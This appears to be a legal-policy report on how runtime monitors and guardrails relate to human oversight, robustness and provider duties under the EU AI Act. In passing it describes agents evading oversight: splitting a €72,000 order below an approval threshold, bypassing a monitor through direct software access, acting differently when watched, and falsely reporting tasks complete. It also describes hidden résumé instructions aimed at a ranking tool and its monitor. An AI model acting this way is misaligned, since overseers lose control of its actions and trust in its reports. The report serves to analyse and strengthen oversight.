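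A timeout doesn't help with the grid component, because the component finishes acting before anyone could respond. People can only set its limits beforehand, review its record afterwards and decide whether to leave it switched on. One of the draft European standards has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is not feasible.

Besanson's simulation, which ran 1,000 orders 50 times, also gives an idea of how many violations a gate prevents and how much review work it creates. When the company checked orders only afterwards, about 27 in each 1,000 went out without the approval they needed, compared with none when it used the gate. A simple if-then rule in the ordering software also stopped them all, so the benefit comes from checking before the action rather than from Besanson's design. When the gate missed 10% of violations and failed to operate 5% of the time, between three and four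 unapproved orders per 1,000 got through. The system also escalated about 160 orders per 1,000, mostly because the supplier was new. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take about 16 hours.

### What advance rules miss

No one can foresee every way an agent might do harm. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and a second AI agent as "CEO". At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Supervision that works in one setting may fail in another where people test it differently.

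Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write complete rules, so they propose revising the rules after each inspection and making the agent hand over unfamiliar or uncertain cases. This helps later applicants more than the first ones. If one application in 200 goes wrong in a way the rules did not anticipate, and staff review 25 of the day's 500 applications, the first such case will take eight working days on average to appear in the sample. By then, the agent will have mishandled about 20 applicants. Later review is therefore a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

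When the manager refuses the €72,000 order, the agent plans again and might propose two orders of €36,000, each below the threshold. A policy on paths could catch this by adding up recent orders to the same supplier, but only if someone has thought to write it. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that an agent able to write and run code might bypass the monitor by contacting the purchasing software directly, so the company has to restrict that ability separately.

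An agent might learn to keep each step just below the thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that current agents do not do this, but call the assumption fragile. It looks more fragile given research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, which indicates that agents can follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. Reviewers also can't rely on an agent's own account. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The log should therefore record what the purchasing or email software actually did.

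**The person who chose the rules may have left.** Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. A compliance officer who chose the rules in March and changed jobs in June is not overseeing the system in September. Baum and colleagues avoid this problem by having one person write, inspect and revise the rules, and they assume that this person works for the deployer. In practice, the rules may come from several sources. Baum and colleagues also allow for default rules from the provider, and Kaptein and colleagues suggest that compliance staff choose from a library of templates.

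Besanson would give each rule an owner, an approval record and a history of changes. The recruiter on duty would then know whom to ask, but would also have to understand the rules well enough to notice when they produce bad results. If only the vendor can change a rule, the recruiter needs at least the authority to stop the agent until the vendor changes it.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time, and that stopping the system or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They argue that this kind of control is hard to establish over agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none, for example, once an applicant has read a rejection.

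The law does not have to accept monitors in place of people just because an agent acts too fast for a person to check each action. If nobody can oversee a particular agent in the way Article 14 requires, its provider cannot lawfully sell it for a high-risk use, however good the monitor is. Nannini and colleagues reach this conclusion for high-risk agents whose behaviour changes over time in ways that nobody can trace. Baum and colleagues say that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents until advance oversight can work, and they doubt that current technology meets their conditions. They leave open whether using such an agent anyway would breach Article 14, because the measures that the article requires depend on the risk, the level of autonomy and the context.

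### Evidence for each action

Some people who work on agents want proof of oversight for every action. The fullest statement of this view is *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform. The post does not represent the Commission's position. According to the post, approving a model and installing a dashboard may be enough for a classifier but not for an agent, which can do damage through a series of tool calls that each look harmless. For each consequential action, the post recommends that the system record whether it permitted the action, denied it or sent it to a person, and why. The system should also record how uncertain its risk score is, because a score of 0.4 calls for more caution if the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45.

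Henri Sirkkavaara defends the post in the comments and identifies the software it recommends as Vaara, an open-source tool that produces such records. Kaptein and colleagues and Besanson also want a record of every step, and they too have designed systems that create one. The view is therefore most common among people with a tool to offer, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the view is wrong.

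Another commenter, Remy Wehrung, objects that the more basic question is why an agent received permission to read, export and delete data. Wehrung adds that regulators do not supervise banks by checking every employee's every keystroke. Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to people for review. Sirkkavaara also argues that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders would have to take the deployer's word that the permissions were justified.

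The text of the Act supports only part of this view. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system, but neither requires a separate oversight decision for each action. The practical argument is stronger, because an overseer who has only daily totals cannot reconstruct the sequence that led to a harm. Still, Janssen's point about logs also applies here, since a record of 20,000 automatic decisions proves only that the monitor was running and leaves open whether a recruiter could have stepped in.

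### What remains for the overseer

If the monitor decides nearly all of the recruitment agent's 20,000 daily steps, the recruiter mainly has to judge the rules. To do that, the recruiter needs to know what each rule is meant to prevent and read applications from first step to last, since single steps rarely reveal a harmful sequence. The recruiter also needs to compare outcomes across groups of applicants, as the head of the research group did with the declined meetings. The recruiter must still be able to stop the agent even when the monitor has found nothing, and must answer escalated cases in time, so the employer needs enough people on duty.

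Baum and colleagues warn that written rules and regular reviews can satisfy a checklist without changing anything. One sign of this would be a year of reviews that never led anyone to change a rule, reverse a decision or pause the agent.

Article 14 leaves room for this arrangement when the steps are minor or people can reverse them in time, but an irreversible rejection still needs a person's attention before it goes out. For the grid component, someone who understands its limits must decide even earlier, before switching it on.

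## How far a monitor can meet the robustness duty in Article 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure, and lets the provider choose how to achieve this. It doesn't mention an overseer, so a monitor that blocks bad rankings without alerting anyone can still be a useful measure under Article 15, even though it fails as human oversight. Its usefulness depends on whether it catches the faults that the system produces.

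### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). That level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to *Recital 74* (Mishcon de Reya). The Act sets no numerical level, but Article 15(2) obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under Article 15(3), the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

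The robustness duty in Article 15(4) requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup plans (something else takes over when a part fails) and fail-safe plans (the system fails in a way that does little harm). A system that keeps learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs become the input for later decisions.

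Article 15(5) covers attacks by outsiders. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with pre-trained components;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
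- confidentiality attacks, which extract protected information;
- flaws in the model.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck distinguish robustness, which concerns unintentional disturbances, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate ones. An unusual page layout that confuses the ranking tool is a robustness problem, while instructions that an applicant hides in white text are a cybersecurity problem. They also note that Article 15(1) calls for an "appropriate" level of robustness while Article 15(4) calls for as much resilience as possible. They do not read either phrase as demanding complete protection.

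### Where a monitor fits

Recital 75 provides the clearest support for using monitors to meet the robustness duty. The version on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives, as an example of a robustness measure, "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation" when certain anomalies appear or the system leaves predetermined boundaries. A monitor that halts the ranking tool when it receives something other than a job application, or when the share of shortlisted applicants suddenly doubles, is such a mechanism. Monitors also detect attacks and respond to them, both of which Article 15(5) expressly mentions.

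The non-binding *Robustness guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, lets providers monitor robustness with a commercial or open-source platform, or build their own, as long as the result meets the Act's requirements. The passage concerns software that tracks a system's performance over time, but nothing in Article 15 suggests that software that blocks should be treated differently.

AESIA distinguishes two ways a system's performance can decline after launch. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because applicants start to list a new vocational certificate. In model drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed, for instance because the employer has redefined the job. A monitor that compares this month's applications with last year's can detect data drift, but it will miss model drift until someone finds out which rankings were wrong.

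AESIA suggests methods that estimate accuracy without that knowledge. One of them, confidence-based performance estimation, uses the model's own confidence scores. If the tool makes 1,000 predictions with 80% confidence in each, about 800 should be right, and a fall in average confidence is a warning. But the estimate is only as reliable as the scores, which may stay just as high when the job changes and the model becomes less accurate.

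Monitors can also help with feedback loops, but they can create them as well. Suppose the provider retrains the ranking tool on data about people whom employers hired. Those people came from the tool's own shortlists, so an early bias against some group leaves few members of that group in the new training data. A fairness monitor could reveal the gap before retraining. A blocker can create a loop because it removes some applications altogether, leaving no data on whether those applicants would have done well. AESIA would apply the duty to periodic retraining as well as to systems that learn automatically.

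Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for robustness. A monitor could directly provide one, detecting drift, and could support two others: switching to a redundant component and handing control to a person when the system fails. The remaining four are stress tests, deliberately injected faults, simulated attacks and a check on whether confidence scores match performance. Testers have to carry these out, and they should test the monitor as well.

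### A weak model behind a good filter

Nolte and colleagues read the duty in Article 15 as applying to the AI system, not to the model inside it. They count the software that processes inputs and outputs as a component of the system. Assessors would look at each component and then combine the results, taking account of how the components affect one another.

This reading helps the monitor vendor, because a provider that builds in a monitor may count its effect when showing that the system complies. A provider could also argue that the model's quality is irrelevant, since only the finished system has to comply. This argument has some merit for accuracy, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not prescribe how to reach it.

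The argument is weaker for robustness. Suppose the ranking tool uses a converter that turns each résumé into plain text, and the converter drops the right-hand column of any two-column page. The provider could repair the converter or buy a monitor that flags odd-looking rankings. If the repair is cheap, a tool that relies on the monitor alone is hardly "as resilient as possible". Article 9 supports this view, since it prioritises eliminating a risk by design over controlling it.

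A runtime monitor cannot do everything Article 15 requires against attacks. Data and model poisoning usually happen before the tool goes into service, so the monitor can at most detect their effects. It can block an answer that leaks another applicant's details, but "resolving" the problem means removing the weakness that allowed the leak, which is a job for the tool's developers.

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists runtime prompt guardrails alongside data cleaning, training a model to refuse, usage restrictions and abuse detection. For the ban on non-consensual sexual images, it treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the harm, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. This test does not govern Article 15, but an authority would probably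 ask for at least as much evidence from a provider that relied on a guardrail in a recruitment tool.

### The faults that get through

A vendor's detection rate comes from the vendor's own test cases and may not hold for the harmful outputs of the provider's tool.

Take 10,000 rankings, of which 2%, or 200, are harmful. The monitor misses 10% of harmful cases in the vendor's tests and wrongly blocks 3% of sound ones. If its misses have nothing to do with what makes the tool fail, it also misses 10% of the tool's harmful rankings:

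0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2% of all rankings

That leaves 20 harmful rankings. Now suppose that the monitor and the tool share blind spots, so that half of the harmful rankings pass:

0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1% of all rankings

Now 100 remain, five times as many, although the vendor's test results were correct.

Shared blind spots do not have to be very large to have this effect. If the monitor misses every harmful ranking inside the blind spot and 10% of those outside it, half of the 200 harmful rankings pass when the blind spot contains about 89 of them, or 44%. The monitor then misses those 89 and about 11 of the other 111.

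The broken converter shows how such a blind spot can arise. An applicant lists a required licence in the right-hand column, the converter drops it, and the tool ranks the applicant near the bottom. If the monitor reads the same converted text, the licence is missing there too, so the monitor passes the low ranking as sound. Two models may also share a weakness because they come from the same base model or learned from similar data. The monitor would be more likely to catch such errors if it read the original document or used a different method, such as comparing outcomes between page layouts.

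This limits what a provider can expect from redundancy, which Article 15(4) recommends. A second monitor with the same error rates would reduce the 20 remaining harmful rankings to two if all the errors were unrelated. If the first monitor had a blind spot that left 100 harmful rankings, a second with the same blind spot would reduce them only to about 90. If the two monitors' false alarms were unrelated, adding the second would also raise wrongly blocked sound rankings from 294 to about 579.

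| | Unrelated misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rankings the tool produces | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful rankings that pass one monitor | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful rankings that pass two monitors | 2 | 90 |
| Sound rankings that one monitor blocks | 294 | 294 |
| Share of rankings passed by one monitor that are sound | 99.8% | 99.0% |

### What accuracy should the provider declare?

The 294 blocked rankings are nearly 3% of everything the tool produces. They complicate the declaration under Article 15(3), because the provider could truthfully state the tool's accuracy in three ways. The model alone is right 98% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, 99.8% of the rankings that reach the recruiter are sound. But only 9,506 of the 10,000 applications, or 95.1%, end in a sound ranking that reaches the recruiter.

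Mishcon de Reya's text of Recital 74 urges providers to give deployers performance figures clearly and without misunderstandings. The 99.8% that a provider would prefer to advertise would not do this alone, because the employer also needs to know how many cases the monitor blocks and what happens to them. A recruiter who ranks the blocked applications by hand spends extra time, but if nobody looks at them, 294 people drop out of the competition because of false alarms.

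An average false-alarm rate can also hide which applicants are affected. A rate of 3% might be 2% for seven-eighths of applicants and 10% for the eighth who write in a second language. The monitor would then add a bias that the tool did not have.

### Testing the two together

The provider can't work out any of these figures from separate tests of the tool and the monitor. It has to run both together on realistic applications, have people label the results, and count what passes and what the monitor blocks. In a random sample of 1,000 rankings, about 20 would be harmful. If the monitor misses two of them, the vendor's 10% miss rate looks plausible, but if it misses ten, the tool and the monitor probably share a blind spot. Twenty harmful rankings are too few to distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 20%, so a provider that needs more precision would have to collect more harmful cases,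 for example from complaints.

The provider also needs information from the vendor, such as which base model the monitor uses. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes the same difficulty with suppliers of general-purpose models, where the provider of the recruitment system remains responsible for its final compliance but may lack the technical details to demonstrate it.

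The test should also cover speed. In one of AESIA's examples, a system scores employees for promotion, and slow processing could lower someone's ranking because their score arrives late. The provider therefore sets minimum hardware requirements and logs the delay. A monitor that adds several seconds to each case could cause the same harm even if all its decisions are correct.

A test result is valid only for the versions the provider tested. If the vendor updates its classifier, the ranking tool that employers use is in effect a different system, even though its provider has changed nothing. The update may catch more attacks but also block more legitimate job applications. Since Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, the provider has good reason to insist on a fixed version or advance notice, and to repeat its tests before switching. AESIA recommends releasing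 the new version to a small group of users first, and wants the documentation updated after each relevant change.

### Attacks on the monitor

Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to resist attempts to exploit its vulnerabilities, and a monitor inside the system adds new ones. The monitor reads the same hostile material as the system it protects, so an applicant who hides instructions for the ranking tool can also hide a false statement for the monitor that an earlier check cleared the application. The monitor may also store a copy of every application and be able to change results, so someone who broke into the vendor's systems could read those applications or alter many rankings.

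Besanson relates runtime checks to an older idea in computer security, the reference monitor. This is a small, tamper-proof component that controls access to a protected resource, and the system invokes it every time. A short rule inside the hiring tool that blocks any rejection without a recruiter's name can come close to this. A large language model in a vendor's cloud is not small, and nobody can verify its behaviour line by line. A gateway fails to check every action if some traffic can bypass it.

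### When the monitor is down

The monitor will at some point be unavailable because of a fault, an overload or a lost connection. The provider must decide in advance whether the system then fails closed, meaning it stops or holds its outputs until the monitor is back, or fails open, meaning it continues unmonitored.

For the ranking tool, failing closed is usually the better choice. Applications wait a few hours or recruiters read them by hand, and little is lost unless a deadline is close. If the tool failed open and handled 10,000 applications that day, all 200 harmful rankings would go through, as many as the monitor would normally miss in ten days. Attackers could also exploit this by overloading the monitor before sending their applications.

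Failing closed lets anyone who can overload the monitor shut down the service. For some systems, such as the infusion pump, a shutdown is worse than a period without monitoring. Disconnecting a power line because a monitor has stopped responding could cut off a hospital. Recital 75 refers to mechanisms that *safely* interrupt a system, which excludes a stop that endangers people.

In its guide, AESIA generally recommends that the system alert the people responsible when robustness is at risk, and that it be able to shut down automatically if they do not respond within a period set as safe. But one of the guide's examples is a system that helps the police identify false crime reports. People must be able to file a report at any station at any time, so the provider runs the system in several data centres so that a fault at one does not suspend the service. An automatic shutdown would stop people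 from filing reports unless officers could keep taking them without the system's assessment.

That exception suggests a better design than a plain choice between open and closed. When the monitor fails, the system can drop to a simpler mode that is safe without it:

- The ranking tool passes applications to the recruiter unranked, in the order in which they arrived.
- The pump continues at the last rate that a doctor approved, within fixed limits, and sounds an alarm.
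- The police system accepts reports but leaves the assessment to officers.

These modes need people who still know how to do the work and are on duty when the switch occurs. They also need testing, and the fault injection that Buscemi and colleagues recommend would be a good way to do it. Testers would switch off the monitor in a copy of the live environment and check that the system does what the provider promises in its documents.

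### Cybersecurity through the Cyber Resilience Act

The provider may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements". According to EUR-Lex, these are software or hardware products together with the remote data processing they need to work.

Article 12(1) of that act, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 - 12)*, treats a high-risk AI system within its scope as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 on three conditions:

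1. The product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements in Part I of Annex I.
2. The manufacturer's processes, including its handling of vulnerabilities, meet the requirements in Part II.
3. The EU declaration of conformity issued under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The new paragraph in Article 42 of the AI Act refers to these conditions without changing them. According to Recital 19 of the Omnibus, the legislators added it to make the existing rule more visible.

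A routine security check is not enough to meet the third condition. Under Recital 77, the risk assessment for such a product should cover attempts by outsiders to change the AI system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks, as well as risks to fundamental rights where relevant. An assessment of the ranking tool that examined passwords and encryption but not hidden text in résumés would not meet this condition. A draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems may eventually provide more detail.

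The rule applies to the high-risk system as a whole. The monitor vendor's declaration for its own product, if it has one, may help the provider's assessment, but the provider still needs a declaration that covers the ranking tool with the monitor in it. The vendor's own duties under the Cyber Resilience Act are separate.

The rule is also limited to cybersecurity. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that accuracy and robustness remain subject to Article 15 itself. A ranking tool could therefore have a valid declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act and still misread every two-column résumé. The firm adds that Article 12(2) of that Act avoids duplicate checks by applying the AI Act's conformity assessment to these products.

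Some providers cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products. It excludes medical devices, so the maker of the infusion pump has to show the pump's cybersecurity under Article 15 and medical device law. It also excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, certified aviation products and marine equipment. A ranking tool that employers install on their own computers fits the definition of a product with digital elements. A tool that they use only through a website may not fit, because the definition covers remote processing that belongs to a product but does not clearly cover a standalone online service.

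The law firm Hannes Snellman says Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements take effect for Annex III systems. A provider that launches a new ranking tool in those nine days would be wise to have separate evidence of the tool's cybersecurity.

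## How duties divide between provider, deployer and monitor vendor

A provider that buys a monitor depends on the vendor for test results, updates and continued service, but it has the same duties as if it had written the monitor itself. The employer that uses the tool also keeps its own duties. The amount of work each has depends on who chose the monitor and when.

### Buying a monitor does not transfer the duty

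Article 16(a) makes the provider responsible for the whole system's compliance. The consolidated text, which *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, makes no exception for parts that another company supplied. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign overseers.

The vendor's duty is to help the provider comply. Their written agreement under Article 25(4) must "enable the provider of the high-risk AI system to fully comply" (European Commission, *Article 25*), which implies that the provider is still responsible for compliance.

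Article 25(1) of the Act moves the provider's duties to another company in three cases. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Only in the first case can a contract allocate the obligations differently. If a monitor vendor promises to "assume all responsibility under Article 14", the promise may entitle the provider to compensation, but it does not change who the provider is.

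### Arrangement A: the provider builds the monitor in

If the provider of the ranking tool licenses an alerting monitor, connects it to the tool and sells the two as one product, the monitor is part of the high-risk system. To the extent that it helps a recruiter oversee the tool, it is also a built-in oversight measure under Article 14(3)(a).

The provider has to test the tool and the monitor together, record the results in the technical documentation and cover both in the conformity assessment. It must also describe the monitor in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the minimum contents, several of which bear directly on a monitor:

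- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the employer can expect, and known circumstances that could affect them, such as a language in which the monitor works badly;
- when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people;
- the human oversight measures, including technical aids for interpreting the output;
- any changes that the provider fixed in advance at the initial conformity assessment;
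- maintenance, including software updates, and how often it is necessary;
- where relevant, how the employer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

This information must be complete, correct and clear. At the rates in the robustness example, the employer should learn that the monitor holds back about 470 of every 10,000 rankings and that about 290 of those are sound. Reviewing all 470 at five minutes each takes about 40 hours, and the employer needs to know this before deciding how many recruiters to assign.

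The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for staying compliant. According to the European Commission's *Article 17*, these must include procedures for modifying the system, tests before, during and after development, and "security-of-supply related measures". If the provider rents its monitor, the supply measures would sensibly include a plan for losing access to it. Small providers may run a simpler quality system, as long as it gives no less protection. A European standard for such systems, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body.

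The employer has only the deployer's duties of use, staffing and monitoring under Article 26, so it does not have to evaluate the monitor from scratch. But if it expects the monitor to hold 5% of rankings, based on the instructions, and the monitor holds 15% for a week, the employer has reason to ask the provider what has changed.

A provider that uses a fixed version of the monitor can test each update before releasing it. If the monitor runs in the vendor's cloud and updates itself, the provider should set limits on updates in advance. For example, it could plan for any update that keeps the detection rate at 88% or more and the false-alarm rate at 4% or less on an agreed test set. The provider will then have foreseen any update within those limits, which matters for the rules on substantial modification.

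If the vendor withdraws the monitor, the remaining tool is not the one the provider assessed. The provider has to switch it to a mode that is safe without the monitor, such as passing on applications unranked, or tell employers to stop using it until a replacement is ready. If 2% of rankings are harmful, the provider needs 5,000 labelled rankings to test a new monitor on 100 harmful ones. At three minutes each, labelling them takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks for one person. A contract that lets the vendor leave at 30 days' notice is therefore a poor basis for a compliance plan.

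### Arrangement B: the provider tells the employer to install it

In the second arrangement, the provider sells the tool without a monitor, but its instructions require the employer to obtain and connect one. The monitor is then an oversight measure under Article 14(3)(b), which covers measures that the provider identifies before sale and that "are appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

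The provider could specify the monitor by its function and a test it must pass, since the Act does not require a brand name. For instance, the provider could allow any monitor that flags at least 85% of the faults and at most 5% of the sound rankings in a test set that comes with the tool. An instruction to "use a suitable guardrail" is too loose, because the employer cannot tell which monitor to install or whether it works well enough.

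The measure must also suit the deployer. An employer that uses the tool through a website cannot implement a monitor that needs access to the tool's intermediate results, so the provider should have built it in. A shop with one part-time recruiter and no IT staff may be unable to install even a simple monitor.

Before sale, the provider has to test the tool with the named monitor, or one that meets the specification, to show that the tool complies when an employer follows the instructions. The employer then has to check that its own installation works as the instructions describe. An employer that never installs the monitor breaches Article 26(1). The provider may also be in breach if it could foresee that many customers would skip this step, because oversight under Article 14(2) must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse.

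The supplier agreement is a poor fit here because the employer buys the monitor and the provider may have no contract with the vendor. Article 25(4) covers tools "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, which is broad enough to include a monitor that the employer installs on the provider's instructions. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* supports a narrower reading, because it describes components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

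In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) draws on that recital to argue for the narrower reading, under which suppliers should have duties only if they have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, the duties could extend to web services whose owners don't know that a high-risk system uses them. The think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading. The concern about unwitting suppliers is still fair, but it hardly applies to a vendor that knows the provider has named its product in the instructions.

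Whichever reading prevails, a provider can't responsibly name a monitoring product in its instructions without knowing the product's error rates and update policy. It should therefore sign an agreement with the vendor before writing the instructions, even though the employer will pay for the licence.

Suppose the instructions name version 4 of the monitor and the vendor moves all its customers to version 5 overnight. The employer has changed nothing, but it is now using the tool in a way the instructions do not describe. It should tell the provider, which must decide whether version 5 is within the limits it set. If the vendor withdraws the monitor, the employer can no longer follow the instructions and must either stop using the tool or use any fallback they contain. The provider can name a replacement for copies of the tool it sells later. For copies already in use, replacing the monitor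 is a change made after sale, so the provider must check whether it is a substantial modification. A provider can avoid much of this trouble by testing and naming two monitors at the outset.

### Arrangement C: the employer buys a monitor on its own initiative

In the third arrangement, the provider does not know about the monitor, which the employer buys a year after the tool, perhaps because its works council is worried about bias. The monitor is not an Article 14(3) measure because the provider did not identify it before selling the tool. The tool must therefore comply without the monitor, and the employer's purchase cannot cure a breach by the provider.

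Under Article 26(3), in the European Commission's text, the duties to follow the instructions and to assign overseers do not affect "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities". An employer could argue that this lets it organise oversight as it likes. Read alone, the wording would allow an employer to replace its recruiters with a monitor as a staffing decision.

But the sentence continues. The freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It concerns how the employer carries out those measures, and it gives no permission to drop them. Suppose that the provider's instructions require a recruiter to look at every rejection before it goes out. The employer may then:

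- choose which recruiters do this and at what hours;
- use the monitor to sort the queue, so that the most doubtful rejections come first;
- probably also hire outside reviewers, if they have the necessary competence and authority.

An employer using outside reviewers would also have to consider their training. According to Recital 8 of the Omnibus, deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of their own staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf (European Parliament and Council).

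The employer may not let the monitor clear the unflagged rejections and have recruiters read only the flagged ones, because this would replace the provider's requirement that a person look at each rejection. At the middle setting from the earlier example, 9,425 of 10,000 rankings would carry no flag. The rejections among them would go out unread, including any that resulted from the 20 faulty rankings.

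If the provider's instructions require less, such as only that a trained recruiter check a random 5% of rankings each week and respond to complaints, the employer can add a monitor that picks out further cases. The employer has the most freedom when the provider has described a result and left the method open. But reading vague instructions as permission for anything would be unwise, because Article 26(2) separately requires overseers with competence, training, authority and support.

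A monitor bought this way can still help the employer with its own duties. Article 26(5) requires the employer to monitor the tool's operation on the basis of the instructions, and a fairness monitor may find a gap that no recruiter would notice. The Omnibus removes one obstacle to finding such gaps. According to its Recital 9, deployers of high-risk systems may now process special categories of personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under the safeguards that already applied to providers.

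If such findings give the employer reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. An employer that installs a fairness monitor and ignores its warnings is in a worse position than one that never received any, because the log is evidence of what it could have known.

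The monitor may also change what goes into the tool. Under Article 26(4), a deployer that controls the input data must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. If a gateway filter removes one in ten applications from people who write in a second language, the data becomes less representative, and the employer is responsible for that.

Nobody has a statutory duty to test this monitor before it goes live, and the provider need not document it, so the employer has to do both to protect itself. If the vendor updates the monitor, the provider's assessment of the tool still holds as long as the monitor does not change how the tool works. If the vendor withdraws the monitor, the tool returns to the state the provider assessed, unless the employer has since cut its recruiters' hours.

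| | A: built in by the provider | B: named in the instructions | C: the employer's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(3) measure? | Yes, under (a), if it helps a person oversee the tool | Yes, under (b), if the employer can implement it | No |
| Who tests it? | Provider, together with the tool | Provider before sale; employer checks its installation | Employer, for its own protection |
| Who documents it? | Provider | Provider; employer should record its settings | Employer |
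| Article 25(4) agreement with the vendor? | Required | Disputed, but the provider needs one | No; employer has an ordinary contract |
| Vendor updates it | Provider tests the update or has set limits for it | Employer tells the provider, which checks it against the limits | Employer tests it again |
| Vendor withdraws it | Provider supplies a fallback or stops use | Employer uses the fallback or stops | Tool must still comply as sold |

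### When the employer becomes the provider

The employer in arrangement C would also take on all of a provider's duties if its monitor changed the ranking tool too much.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (Schnurr 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The idea comes from EU product law. In Schnurr's summary of the Commission's "Blue Guide" to that law, the test is whether a change takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk.

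The provider designed the ranking tool to hold each rejection until a recruiter approves it, and its assessment assumed that a person could stop a rejection. The employer then connects its new monitor to the tool's email function, so that any rejection the monitor passes goes out at once. This change meets the test because it removes the recruiter's chance to stop a rejection, which affects compliance with Article 14, and the provider had not planned for it. The employer therefore becomes the provider of its version of the tool.

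If the employer had kept the approval screen but told recruiters to click through it, the system itself would be unchanged, the employer would be in breach of Article 26, and the applicants would be no better off. Schnurr proposes that future guidance list changes to human oversight arrangements among those that can affect compliance, so an authority might one day treat the two cases the same way.

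By contrast, a monitor that only reads copies of finished rankings and adds a note to those it flags as odd is probably not a substantial modification. It doesn't change the tool's inputs or outputs, so the tool would work the same if the employer removed it. The tool's purpose is still to rank applicants, and recruiters still carry out every check that the instructions require. There is some doubt because recruiters may look less carefully at rankings without a note, as Skitka's students did when their aid gave no prompt, but that is a change in their attention rather than in the AI system.

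Many cases lie between these two. Schnurr's typology, proposed for the Commission's guidelines, lists changes that *may* alter the risk, including reconfigured input and output filters, replaced guardrails and altered safety thresholds. Suppose the tool has a built-in monitor and the instructions allow the employer to set its threshold anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. If the provider tested the tool at both ends, an employer that moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a change the provider foresaw. An employer that finds a way to set the threshold to 0.95, so that the monitor hardly ever alerts anyone, has left the range the provider assessed.

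In a harder example from Schnurr, a human resources department uses the provider's settings page to adjust the ranking tool's scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Schnurr doesn't settle the case. The settings page suggests that the provider expected some changes, but not that it assessed every combination.

A gateway filter that blocks applications before they reach the tool is also a difficult case. The employer could argue that the tool is unchanged and only receives fewer applications. An authority could reply that the filter and the tool now jointly determine who gets considered, and that the filter has added a hazard by removing qualified people without anyone seeing their applications. The authority's view seems stronger if the filter's rejections are final than if a recruiter reads everything it blocks.

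An employer can also become a provider by changing the purpose of the monitor. Suppose the monitor records how often each recruiter overrules the tool, and the employer starts using an AI-generated score from these records in performance reviews. Annex III lists evaluating workers' performance as a high-risk use. If the monitor was not high-risk before, this new use makes it high-risk and makes the employer its provider under Article 25(1)(c), even though the ranking tool is unchanged.

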